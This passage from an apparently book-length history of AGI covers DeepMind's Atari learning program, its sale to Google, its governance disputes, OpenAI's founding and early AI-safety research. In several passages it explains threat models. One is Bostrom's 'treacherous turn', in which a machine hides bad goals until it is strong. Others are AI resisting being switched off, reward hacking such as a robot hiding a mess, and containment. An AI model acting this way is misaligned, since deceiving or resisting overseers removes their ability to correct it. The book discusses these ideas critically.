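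Legg used job interviews to find out whether candidates could cope with the company's aims. He told TIME that he would explain how soon AGI could arrive and what it could do. He did this because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers", and he wanted people who were comfortable thinking far beyond the current state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, later the chief operating officer, left the interview process worried about her children's future.

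### Learning Atari from the screen

DeepMind tested its ideas on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s. This resembled the roadmap workshop's video-game scenario, but with simpler games. Hassabis had learned to think in terms of games through chess and *Theme Park*, but games also suited the research because they give a learning program a clear score and unlimited practice.

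The program was called a deep Q-network, or DQN. It combined a neural network of the kind that had won the ImageNet competition with Q-learning, an established method in which a program learns the value of each available move. The Q-value of a move is the total future score that the player can expect after making it and then playing as well as possible, with later points counting slightly less than immediate ones. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes the standard set-up, in which the program sees the pixels and the reward and responds with joystick movements. DQN repeated this cycle millions of times:

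1. It took the four most recent images, turned them grey and shrank each to 84 by 84 pixels. A single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving, but four do.
2. The network turned these 28,224 numbers into one Q-value for each joystick move.
3. The program made the move with the highest value. Early in training it usually moved at random instead, and it kept making some random moves later so that it went on discovering things.
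4. It stored the images, the move, the change in score and the images that followed.
5. It drew a random handful of old records from this store and corrected the network's estimates for them.

The correction relies on the rule that a move's value should equal its immediate reward plus 0.99 times the value of the best move available afterwards. Suppose the program is playing *Breakout*, in which a bat bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and it breaks a brick for one point. The network had valued that move at 9, and it values the best next move at 10. The corrected estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the program adjusts the network's connections to move its estimate slightly from 9 towards 10.9.

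After many corrections, the value of breaking a brick spreads back to the moves that made it possible, such as sliding the bat under the ball a second earlier. A point won 100 moves later counts for 0.99^100, or about 0.37, of a point. Adams and colleagues had written that nobody had shown a scalable way for a machine to work out which of many earlier actions had earned a reward, but DQN could do this for many games.

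The random draw in the last step mattered because successive images in a game are nearly identical, and neural networks learn badly from a long run of similar examples. Shuffling old experiences fixed this, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance dropped severely when the researchers switched the store off. The later version also used a second, slowly updated copy of the network to estimate the next move's value, so that the learning target did not shift every time the network learned something.

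DeepMind published the first results in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Volodymyr Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu, David Silver and their colleagues followed with a paper in *Nature* in February 2015. Papernotes' *Nature DQN* summarises that paper's results.

| | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Games attempted | 7 | 49 |
| Games on which it beat earlier learning programs | 6 | 43 |
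| Comparison with people | Better than an expert on 3 | At least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 |

Each percentage places the network's score for a game on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%. If random play scores 100 points, the tester 900 and the network 700, the network gets 100 × (700 − 100) / (900 − 100) = 75%. The *Nature* paper's title refers to "human-level control", for which the threshold was 75%, and the network fell below it on 20 of the 49 games. By this measure, it scored about 13 times as high as the tester on *Breakout* and zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the latter, a player must climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, so a program that starts by moving at random never gets a reward to learn from.

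The comparison also favoured the network because it practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, roughly 450 times as long as the tester, who had about two hours. Andrew Ng's point about the inefficiency of machine learning also applied to DeepMind.

DeepMind's achievement was a single design that learned all 49 games with the same settings, though the company had to train a new network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. Although the learning method was fairly general, each player it produced was as narrow as Deep Blue.

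In 2011, Kruel asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. Legg answered that people would be "getting close" when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and "transfer understanding across games". By 2015 his company, DeepMind, had achieved the first part. If that had been enough, human-level AI would have been due by 2020, but transfer was much harder. In 2020 DeepMind succeeded on 57 Atari games by adding a controller that adjusted how the program learned in each game, but the program did not carry understanding from one game to another. Systems with skills that carry over to unseen games, such as NitroGen, came later and learned partly by copying people.

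### The sale to Google

DeepMind needed more money than investors would give it, and Hassabis disliked raising it. Several very rich people wanted to buy the company, including Larry Page of Google, who was interested partly because his father had been an academic who worked on early AI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis went to dinner with Mark Zuckerberg mainly to hurry Google along. Zuckerberg said he would make AI central to Facebook. Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3D printing to see how he would respond, and Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than other technologies.

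Elon Musk was already an investor. He had told Hassabis that his rockets were the most important project in the world, because people on Mars would survive if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that a hostile AI could build its own rocket and follow them. After a long silence, Musk decided he wanted to work on AI too, and he later tried to buy DeepMind. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned him down because Musk lacked serious computing power, while Google had plenty.

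Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million, or about $658 million. A review of Mallaby's book on the blog Digitopoly dates the purchase to 2013, but Google announced it in January 2014, and other reports agree with Mallaby. Google accepted two unusual conditions that the founders had requested. It would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and it would set up an ethics board to oversee AGI.

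Mallaby rejects the complaint that Britain sold a national champion too early, pointing out that Google went on to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London. Digitopoly's reviewer finds it hard to imagine another path for DeepMind, since only a handful of companies could provide what it needed. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money without selling themselves outright, although both came to rely on large technology companies for computers and investment. Doing so would have been even harder in 2014, when nobody had made much money from general AI.

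### The ethics board

DeepMind's ethics board was the first formal arrangement for restraining an AGI project inside a large company. DeepMind refused to name the board's members, and the board met properly only once, in 2015, at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The guests, who included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans. Within months both men were backing a rival laboratory, OpenAI, which Musk and Sam Altman set up largely in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind.

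Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and they then used what they had heard to double-cross him. Musk, who had spent a year resenting DeepMind's refusal to sell to him, denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, citing his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. This account comes mostly from DeepMind's side. Musk could answer that a board chosen by Google was a weak safeguard, and that someone alarmed by its plans had every reason to do more than serve on the board.

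Whichever version is right, the outsiders who understood AGI well enough to supervise DeepMind, and were rich enough to be independent of Google, were also the people most able to start a competitor. To avoid this conflict, the board would have needed members with no such ambitions, or a binding agreement not to compete.

The episode damaged Hassabis's hope that the best scientists would build AGI together, on one team, possibly at a secluded research centre. He held this hope more strongly than Legg's venture-fund plan implied. According to Mallaby, he liked that DeepMind's first office was next to the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he compared the company to the Manhattan Project. A single team could slow down as it neared AGI without worrying about being overtaken, but once two laboratories were racing, each had to consider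 what the other would do.

Legg had warned in 2011 that an arms race might follow if the mainstream became alarmed too late. Instead, the race began when a few rich people became alarmed early, while most researchers still thought AGI was decades away. This small group announced its laboratory publicly and said it would be open.

### Patients, Go and proteins

Google's purchase also made DeepMind responsible for useful products. Suleyman ran an applied division, which looked for immediate uses for the company's methods. The division used machine learning to cut the energy Google spent on cooling its data centres, by up to 40% in tests. DeepMind also built WaveNet, which generated much more natural speech, and Google later used it in its voice assistant.

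From 2015 DeepMind worked with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient showed signs of acute kidney injury. Streams applied a standard National Health Service formula to blood tests and sent the result to a doctor's phone, without using AI. The hospitals gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law, chiefly because it had not properly told patients how it was using their data.

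In 2018 Google announced that its own health division would take over the Streams team. DeepMind had promised never to link the patients' data to Google's products, and critics thought the move broke that promise. Google said that the hospitals still controlled the data. The dispute was about privacy and consent, not superintelligence, but it raised the question of whether DeepMind could make a promise that its owner would have to keep, which the ethics board had failed to settle.

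After Atari games, DeepMind's researchers turned to Go, a board game much harder for computers than chess. The first player has 361 possible moves, the second 360 and the first then 359, so there are about 46.7 million ways to play the first three moves. In 2016 their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a match in South Korea with a $1 million prize.

DeepMind then turned to proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into intricate shapes. A protein's shape determines what it does and which drugs will attach to it, but finding that shape in the laboratory could take years. Within about two years DeepMind had the best prediction program in the world. The head of the project wanted to declare victory and thought the accuracy Hassabis asked for was impossible. Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings to hear whether they still had plenty of ideas to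 try. They did, so he replaced the head and continued the project. This was a better judgement than the ones that had caused Elixir to fail. By 2020 the program, AlphaFold, could predict shapes accurately enough to be useful, and Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024.

AlphaFold is a narrow system that does one task, predicting protein structures. DeepMind had put AGI on the front of its business plan, but its greatest success came from the kind of AI that the AGI community had formed to move away from. Hassabis would say that AlphaFold and the pursuit of AGI come from the same interest in using intelligence to understand nature, but DeepMind did not need AGI to build AlphaFold.

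### Project Mario

After the ethics board failed, the founders kept trying to restrain Google. For years they negotiated for a separate legal status, an effort code-named Project Mario. A Wall Street Journal report citing people familiar with the plans, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), confirms the outline of Mallaby's account. One idea was to use a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because the founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

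Suleyman, who was in charge of near-term products, pressed harder than DeepMind's other leaders for outside oversight of AGI. Relations with Google became tense. Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, was more interested in products than Page had been, and by 2017 he and Hassabis were at odds. Digitopoly describes the underlying conflict as one between an engineering company that served customers and a scientific laboratory that wanted to choose its own problems.

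DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position with Google. It had sold itself to get computers and salaries, and it would still need both if it left. Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for the company and was spending a great deal more every year to run it, so it had little reason to give up the results. The founders' main threat was to leave, perhaps with a large part of their staff, but they would have had to find billions of dollars elsewhere.

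Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at Google in December 2019, and now leads a group at Microsoft. The founders had wanted an arrangement under which Google could not decide alone, but in April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. He said an ethics board would instead review the company's research and how Google applied it. Most of the board's members would be senior Google executives.

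DeepMind lost the last of its independence two years later. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and when Mallaby visited Hassabis soon afterwards, Hassabis told him "this is war". DeepMind had underestimated how much language models would improve as they grew. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, which Ng had helped to start. In the announcement, Hassabis said that the new Google DeepMind would work with "greater speed" and simplify its decision-making. The merger combined the applied laboratory and the AGI laboratory into a single organisation whose main product was the Gemini models.

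### What survives in Google DeepMind

Legg became Chief AGI Scientist after the merger and continued to lead research on making AGI safe. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve this problem by 2028, meaning they would be able to ensure that powerful systems behave as their creators intend and don't develop harmful goals of their own. He also gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. If the two were independent, the chance of having AGI by then without a solution would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, but they are surely not independent. If safety becomes tractable as people learn how AGI works, as Legg thought in 2011, the figure would be lower. Someone who expects the last steps to AGI to go very fast would put it higher.

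He was optimistic partly because he thought language models had overcome some of the difficulties that early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and he complained that pessimists had not updated their views. Language models do understand human values rather well. But Yudkowsky mainly feared a machine that understood what people wanted and pursued something else, and better understanding doesn't address that.

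Google DeepMind published a detailed plan for AGI safety in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the plan focuses on preventing people from misusing the technology and on spotting dangerous capabilities early. In it, DeepMind also criticises Anthropic for paying too little attention to training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for relying too heavily on alignment research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the plan an "admirable effort" but thought it fell well short of what the risks demand. By then Google had dropped its 2018 public pledge not to build AI for weapons, in a blog post that Hassabis co-signed, and the condition on military use that the founders won in 2014 no longer meant much.

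Hassabis stopped running the laboratory in August 2026 and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. In a memo to staff, he wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to influence what came next (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Albergotti reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026) that nobody had pushed Hassabis out. Hassabis had never much enjoyed being a technology executive. At the time, Google's models were about six months behind the best on coding, and Jumper had left for Anthropic.

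Demis Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had started DeepMind's deep learning team and led the Atari work, according to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*. He reports directly to Pichai, which settles the old question of who is in charge, and he told staff to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Google also broke up the team behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known narrow model, and moved some of its members to other work, as Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down, but will remain* (2026) reported. So the company now spends its effort on general models, as the founders intended. In April, Hassabis told an interviewer that these models still do not learn continuously from new experience, according to Tom's Guide. The Atari networks had the same weakness, since they stopped learning when training ended.

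The concern about extinction survives mainly in research and public argument. When Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute in September, their opening essay listed "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" among the dangers. Constantin reports that the institute's essays carry a notice that they are not Google's official view. According to CNA, the first three cover AI safety, economic policy and "new utopianism". The institute's remit gives it no power to stop or delay a model.

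Google now looks a little like the venture fund Legg described in 2009. Besides running its own laboratory, it plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, $30 billion of which depends on Anthropic meeting performance targets. It is also backing Discovery Loop, a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to build AI that improves itself with little human help. In Legg's version, however, the parent would turn to safety once a team was making serious progress. Google has no such arrangement with the companies it funds. The proposal to slow down came instead from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Legg told the Financial Times that it was "interesting directionally" and "worth considering".

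## The Puerto Rico conference and the founding of OpenAI

In 2011 Legg thought that too few people knew about the danger of AGI. That changed over about eighteen months, beginning in the summer of 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. In January 2015 leading AI researchers spent four days in Puerto Rico with people who feared AGI, and in December Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI. People worried about AGI funded both the first open competition for AI safety grants and OpenAI, which hoped to build general AI before Google did.

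### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom builds on the orthogonality thesis and the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explains that even a machine that wanted only paperclips might get rid of people to stop them from switching it off. If the first superintelligence is far ahead of everything else, nobody can correct it, so its builders have to get its goal right the first time. Testing may not help, because a machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to need to. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". He concluded that the first superintelligence would need a goal that was truly good for humanity, and that nobody knew how to find such a goal or build it in.

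The conclusion depends heavily on that lead. If several machines of similar strength appeared over a number of years, people might be able to correct a bad one, or use the others to restrain it. Goertzel expected something like this, and OpenAI's founders later hoped for it.

Most of the argument in *Superintelligence* had already appeared in papers by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, but the book reached people who had never read those papers, including Musk and Altman. Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking also publicly expressed concern about AI. Bostrom did not suggest stopping AI research, and thought the question of whether to stop it "somewhat idle" because people in many fields had reasons to keep making small advances.

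### Four days in San Juan

The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and staffed it with volunteers. Its first large event was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that researchers could talk about AGI without the "reputation risk" that Goertzel had noticed in 2006.

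The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders on the scientific organising committee, along with Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. About 80 people appear in the group photograph, which does not include Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and Robin Hanson attended, as did Musk, Dileep George of Vicarious, Google's chief lawyer, several economists and Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build the Toronto network and was then working at Google.

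The programme mixed the subjects, so economists who came to discuss jobs also heard about superintelligence. On Sunday morning, Hassabis and George spoke about how and when people might create human-level AI. In the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Legg and Yudkowsky were on the panel.

The institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the same month. Its signatories call for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and their central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni signed it alongside Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Other signatories include Steve Wozniak, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Itamar Arel, who had hosted the roadmap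 workshop. Ng, who that year compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, is not among the prominent signatories. The letter now has more than 11,000 signatures, but they show agreement on a very mild claim.

### Short-term and long-term priorities

The letter came with a longer document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), written with help from people at the conference. Its short-term and long-term sections use the same four technical headings.

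| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Prove properties of the software in a self-driving car | Prove properties of a system that rewrites itself many times |
| Validity: was it the right specification? | A robot vacuum cleaner that finds a loophole in its instructions | A very capable system that seizes control of its own reward signal |
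| Security: can anyone tamper with it? | Keep attackers out of an AI system | Keep an AI system inside a "container" |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Pass the steering safely between a car and its driver | Build a system that does not resist being switched off |

The vacuum cleaner example shows how similar the problems in the two columns are. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". It can mislead if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Suppose ψ is "clean up as much dirt as possible". The robot can satisfy ψ by forever emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The designer should have required a clean floor. A far more capable system that learns from rewards could make a similar mistake on a larger scale, by manipulating the reward signal instead of doing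 the job the reward is meant to measure.

Verification differs more between the near-term and long-term columns. An AI that designs its own successor would need to prove that the successor reasons correctly. But Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies only on proofs cannot, in the obvious way, verify a successor that reasons as it does. Soares and colleagues at MIRI were working on this problem, and Russell and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could solve it.

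The labels therefore describe how powerful the system is, not when the work should start, since Russell and colleagues wanted people to work on both columns at once. They dealt with timing in one paragraph, arguing that few people would confidently call the chance of human-level AI negligible. As an example of a confident prediction that failed, they cited Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They argued that a modest investment in safety is justified as long as the chance is not negligible, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down.

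The insurance argument is a good reason to spend a few million dollars on research, but it doesn't support the risk-first claim that nobody should build AGI until the safety problem is solved. Russell and colleagues did not raise that claim or take a position on how large the danger was. The division evaded the main disagreement, but it was useful. Goertzel and Yudkowsky could both sign without giving up anything they had said about the Scary Idea, and Etzioni could sign in 2015 and argue in 2016 that superintelligence was nowhere on the foreseeable horizon. More modestly, the document allowed a researcher to work on a safety problem without first professing a belief about AGI.

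The division also oddly confined jobs, law, privacy and autonomous weapons to the short-term section, although a machine that could do every job would disrupt employment far more than any short-term system. "Long-term" came to mean loss of control, which left out other ways AGI could go wrong.

### Musk's $10 million

Ten days after the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, announced that most of it would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Nearly 300 teams applied in the first round. According to Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 won a total of about $7 million, of which $6 million was Musk's and the rest came from Open Philanthropy. They included:

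- Paul Christiano, who proposed a system that acts as its human operator would have acted if asked. This was a compromise between a tool and an agent.
- Owain Evans, who wanted machines to infer what people want from their choices, even though people plan badly, procrastinate and give in to impulses.
- Thomas Dietterich, who wanted AI to notice a situation that its designers had not foreseen, and then to be cautious and ask for help.
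- Heather Roff, who studied how people could keep meaningful control of AI weapons.
- Seth Baum, who planned to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence and estimate the probability of each.

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI also won a grant, for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge. One small project, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, addressed the subject of the conference directly. It set out to model how the safety field should divide its money between near-term and long-term work. He noted that future researchers, who may be more numerous, can still take up long-term problems, whereas near-term problems have to be solved now or not at all. But people naturally tend to neglect distant problems.

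The grants covered a wide range of subjects, but Open Philanthropy, whose adviser Dario Amodei helped review the applications, found deep learning somewhat under-represented. It suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and some leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between rounds. Deep learning researchers had better offers from companies and, by the end of the year, from Musk.

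### "Someone other than Google"

According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that he traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Larry Page of Google, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours humans over digital life. Musk gave this account in a lawsuit where it helped him appear as humanity's defender. The emails from 2015 are better evidence, because the people who wrote them did not expect strangers to read them.

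In the first email in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, dated 25 May 2015, Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and the researchers would earn what they might at a start-up. A month later he proposed that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

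Some of the founders' reasons and plans concerned the dangers of AI. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an October email in which Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, to act as a "second key" before anyone released something dangerous. Musk told Altman that he had to act on his belief that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". Russell and colleagues had separated near-term from long-term problems, but Musk, who paid for research on the long-term problem, thought it was a near-term one.

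Elon Musk wanted to call OpenAI "Freemind", to contrast with what he saw as the "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" of Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

OpenAI's founders feared what would happen if Google or Hassabis controlled the first AGI. Bostrom's fear was different, since his paperclip machine kills its owner along with everyone else. People who mainly fear a dictator will want many people to have AGI, while those who mainly fear the machine will want fewer people to build it, and to build it more slowly.

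Altman's reasoning depended on three assumptions: that AGI was coming anyway, that a new laboratory would handle it better than Google, and that starting one would not make everyone hurry. The third looks wrong. One commenter on the email archive argues that OpenAI dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competitor. Another doubts that a better conversation with Page would have changed anything, because people like Musk tend to find a reason to do the most important thing themselves.

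### Recruiting with a mission

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints the statement by Sutskever, the research director, and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer. They described a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. They said it was equally hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society and how much it could damage it, and that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits the word "safely".

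*A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) noted that OpenAI launched during the year's biggest AI conference. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." His draft of the announcement warned that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", which was changed to "the work is difficult" in the published version.

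OpenAI's pay was low by the field's standards. It first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, then raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch because Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make them all huge counteroffers. According to Brockman's notes, Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million. If that offer was firm, he gave up nearly $1 million a year, before counting the value of his small share in Y Combinator. Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and that DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side.

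The mission also helped to raise money, though less than the $1 billion OpenAI announced. Brockman had been thinking of $100 million. Musk suggested $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI gave that total in its announcement and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk put in $38 million in the first years. That is still nearly four times what he gave to safety research.

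### How open, and under whose control

Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name the court removed wrote to Musk that publishing AI research would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, citing an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever fairly summarised the essay as arguing that if a hard takeoff is possible and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe one first. He replied that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to AGI. The "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". Sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", he wrote, and Musk replied "Yup".

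This was not entirely secret. In March 2016 Brockman prepared a similar answer for *Wired*, saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be best later. But the public answer was about benefiting the world and left out recruitment.

By September 2017 the founders agreed that the work needed far more money than donors would give, and they were negotiating who would control a proposed company. One proposal would have given Musk 51.2% of it. Brockman and Sutskever told him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it made no sense to create a structure that would let him become the dictator. They also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk stopped funding OpenAI, wrote in January 2018 that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and left the board soon after.

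OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the founding mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an analysis by Chinese lawyers, notes that the jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Claims about competition remain, and the judge has appointed a mediator.

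### Concrete problems

While OpenAI was hiring, some of the people who had argued about AGI in earlier years found a way to study the danger on ordinary systems. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei was then at Google Brain and joined OpenAI soon afterwards. Christiano was another co-author, and so was John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and used a cleaning robot as their running example. They listed five problems:

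- side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean
- reward hacking, such as covering a mess so that the robot can't see it
- scalable oversight, or how to train a robot when people can check only a little of its work
- safe exploration, so that the robot doesn't experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket
- distributional shift, when habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory

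Work on side effects shows how a worry about superintelligence became an experiment. In a made-up example, a robot earns 100 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 10 steps but breaks a vase, and the way around takes 14. The robot breaks the vase because that route scores 90 points and the other scores 86. It does this without any hostility toward the vase, just as Bostrom's machine could harm people without hostility toward them.

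The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but then the robot would break the lamp. A more general remedy is to subtract a penalty, *p*, for everything the robot changes. Both routes move the box, and the direct route also breaks the vase, so the direct route now scores 90 − 2*p* and the way round scores 86 − *p*. The robot goes round the vase if *p* is more than 4. If *p* is more than 86, both routes score less than zero, and the robot does best by standing still.

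A penalty for changes also depends on what the room is compared with. If the robot loses points for any difference from how the room looked at the start, it has a reason to keep people out, because they might move a chair. Amodei and his colleagues suggested comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. They proposed testing such ideas in a simple simulated room with many obstacles, which would be changed at random to see whether the robot had learned to be careful in general or only to avoid breaking vases.

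This approach went further than the two-column document of 2015 because a single experiment could now interest both a builder of household robots and a reader of Bostrom. It still left out what Bostrom feared most, a machine that behaves well only until it is strong. Testing can catch a simulated robot that knocks over a vase, because the robot does so whether or not anyone is watching, but the machine Bostrom feared would pass the same test.

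### AGI as a corporate story

Some scholars think talk of AGI matters mainly for how it helps the companies. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which soon ends in success or disappointment, from "deep hype", whose promises lie so far ahead that nobody can check them. On this account, investors can keep believing in AGI because everything about it is uncertain, including its definition and arrival date, and the story also makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future.

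Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Each man denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Each treats AGI as the next stage of history, admits some risks within an optimistic story, and makes his kind of company seem indispensable without mentioning that it sells products. Barkett thinks their position at the head of the field led them to write so similarly, since they are rivals with very different attitudes to risk. On this view, such essays help create the authority on which they seem to rest.

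The 2015 emails support part of this. Musk chose the $1 billion figure for its effect, and the founders said openness was good for recruitment. The announcement called for an institution that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", which fits Barkett's pattern nine years earlier. Altman's first plan gave five unelected men, four of them billionaires, the final say on what was good for the world.

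The critique is weaker as an explanation of why people talked about AGI at all. Legg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were worried before there was any money in it, and Goertzel talked about AGI for years without raising $5 million a year. Investors came after neural networks began to succeed. The founders were also as alarmed in private as in public, although this is imperfect evidence because Altman was pitching to a donor who feared AI. Barkett grants that two essays are not enough to rule out imitation or shared market pressures, and that a sceptic could read them as mere signals to investors.

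The claim that nobody can check the promises now looks wrong, because respondents at AGI-09 gave dates for particular milestones and machines have reached some of them early. It is also hard to see what could count against the critique if both optimistic forecasts and warnings of catastrophe are evidence for it. And a claim can be true even if a company gains from it.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. All four had taken part in the events of 2015. Hassabis helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, Musk spoke there and paid for the grants, Amodei read the applications, and Altman started OpenAI because he thought nobody could stop AI. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants more time for safety work between one generation of models and the next.

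Critics can read this as another claim to stewardship, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead. But it would also cost them revenue and delay what they have promised investors. Jensen Huang, who signed the 2015 letter and promised OpenAI one of Nvidia's first new supercomputers in 2016, opposed a slowdown.

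## AI safety and AI ethics as separate communities

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, published another open letter. It called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) recounts that some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also worked on AI risks. They said the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored the harm that AI companies were already doing.

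These critics worked in AI ethics, a field that studies harms from systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. The institute belonged to AI safety, which many people by then took to mean keeping a powerful AI under human control. The 2015 research priorities had covered both subjects in one document, but eight years later each had its own community, and the two distrusted each other.

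### Conferences and forums

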